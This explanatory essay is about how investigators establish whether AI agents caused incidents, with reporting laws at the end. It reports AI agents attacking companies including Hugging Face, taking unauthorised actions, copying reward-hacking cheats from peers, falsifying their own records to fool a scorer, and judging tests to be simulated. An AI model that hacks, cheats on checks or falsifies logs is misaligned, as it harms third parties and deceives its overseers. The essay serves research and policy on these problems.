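The agent's surroundings also change in a rerun, because investigators can't attack the real company again. In longer reruns, another model has to make up the replies from the company's computers. A rerun that starts in the middle also includes everything the agent had already done. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

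Starting from the beginning avoids that problem, but the model may detect that the exercise is simulated. In new simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake, which this time was correct. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these percentages to the real world.

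Sometimes investigators can't rerun the model. OpenAI had deactivated the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in its incident, so Wijk and colleagues could only read what the model had written.

### Copies and a shared fault

If 700 patients had the same rare reaction to a drug, hardly anyone would doubt that the drug caused it, because the patients would differ in age, genes and other illnesses, and most would never have met. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face provide much less evidence about how AI agents behave in general, because nearly all of them were copies of one model, working on the same kind of task and reading the same messages.

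Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between the behaviour of any two of them. If *ρ* is 0.1, 700 agents provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and if it is 0.5, about as much as two. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these agents, but it is unlikely to be tiny, because hundreds of them turned to the attack within hours of reading about another agent's success.

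The same applies on a smaller scale to Opus 4.7. It attacked one real company in four separate runs, but all four were attempts at the same exercise, with the same misleading name. Anthropic sensibly counts them as a single incident.

One outside partner had built all the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, and a shared configuration error left them connected to the internet. As with the contaminated L-tryptophan, this raises the question of whether the product itself or a fault in some batches did the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is very likely true, but the error only gave the model internet access, and the harm also required the model to attack someone.

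Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case without the configuration error. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, staff had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model again took unauthorised actions. So it could overstep its limits without that error, although one more case can't show how often it would. In all these tests, the models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so their behaviour is weak evidence about everyday use.

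### Looking for the cause in training

The transcripts show which model acted, but not which part of its training was responsible. Anthropic searched the training records of Mythos 5 for cases in which the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website was only simulated, and found them in about 0.025% of training episodes. The websites in those episodes really were simulated. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so the rewards were not obviously encouraging it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

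But it did have the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account of the goblins lacked. Engineers had trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same half-trained model. One received more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. Anthropic scored both for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The version with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8, and the released version about 4.1.

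The company had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model, partly because its employees found the model easier to use without them. It now calls that decision a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that the extra exercises reduce biased reasoning, at least in the 12 scenarios tested, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the upload.

Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face incident. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Rewards for cheating may therefore have contributed to OpenAI's incident, although OpenAI trained its agents differently.

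Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so the outside groups could not check the records most likely to show how this began.

### Does cheating spread between agents?

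Some agents might have attacked Hugging Face even if they had never seen the message board. We can't tell how many from the incident, because nobody ran the same agents without the board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) made this kind of comparison for a much milder offence, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

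When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison is imperfect because the cheats came from live teammates and may have been more common on some problems than others. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for one model and from 17% to 58% for another.

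The experiments also revealed a cause that would have been hard to find in a transcript. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions, rather than being in a team. It said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, four of 68 team agents did. If both groups were equally likely to cheat, the chance of a difference at least this large in that direction would be about one in 8 million.

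Vaid also kept the cheat identical and changed only its label. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because it had been accepted, but written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so the change in behaviour is better evidence. Most agents still copied the cheat when told about the audit, perhaps because the cheat also showed them how to pass the test.

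These results are precise for the models and tasks that Vaid used, but they don't apply to every agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating in such cases could be as high as about one in 28. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

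The experiments support general causation, since they show that seeing others break a rule can lead agents to break it. That makes it more credible that the message board drew agents into the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". But breaking into a company is more serious than cheating on a faulty test, and the experiments can't show how many of the 700 would have attacked alone.

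### Five outages in a week

People may also suspect AI when there is no transcript. Suppose computer outages hit five well-known organisations in the same week, and commentators wonder whether AI agents were responsible.

Computer systems failed long before anyone used AI agents, so a cluster of outages is weak evidence against the agents. If 200 organisations are prominent enough for their outages to make national news, and each has one every two years, the average is about 1.9 a week. Five or more would fall in the same week about twice a year by chance alone. A severe outage can also have nothing to do with AI.

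AI could still have contributed indirectly, for example if an organisation broke something while rushing to fix a software flaw that AI had found. To test this, investigators would need to know what each organisation had changed just before its systems failed, and why.

### Which incidents must companies report?

Two laws require AI companies to report some kinds of incident even if they have happened only once. One of them, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

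The law lists four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model or because the developer lost control of it. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

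The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines of two to 15 days. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires a report once the provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood of such a link".

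Both laws select incidents mainly by severity and leave the cause to be determined case by case. A failure of critical infrastructure is not in itself a reason to suspect AI, whereas most diagnoses on the European Medicines Agency's list of designated medical events are reason enough to suspect a drug. The fourth category in SB 53 is closest to that list because it describes something only an AI model can do.

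The break-ins of 2026 don't fit these rules well. Neither investigation reports a death or injury. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, apparently to fool a scoring program, and it is debatable whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, a serious cyberattack would count under the code of practice, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption might exclude OpenAI's research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

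A list closer to the medical one would name what an agent did instead of the damage it caused. It might include using passwords the agent wasn't given, entering a computer outside its task, or altering its own log. Companies would then have to report the first case even if nobody was hurt. They should file one report for each underlying fault and state how many agents were involved. Otherwise, a single incident like OpenAI's could look like 700 separate incidents.
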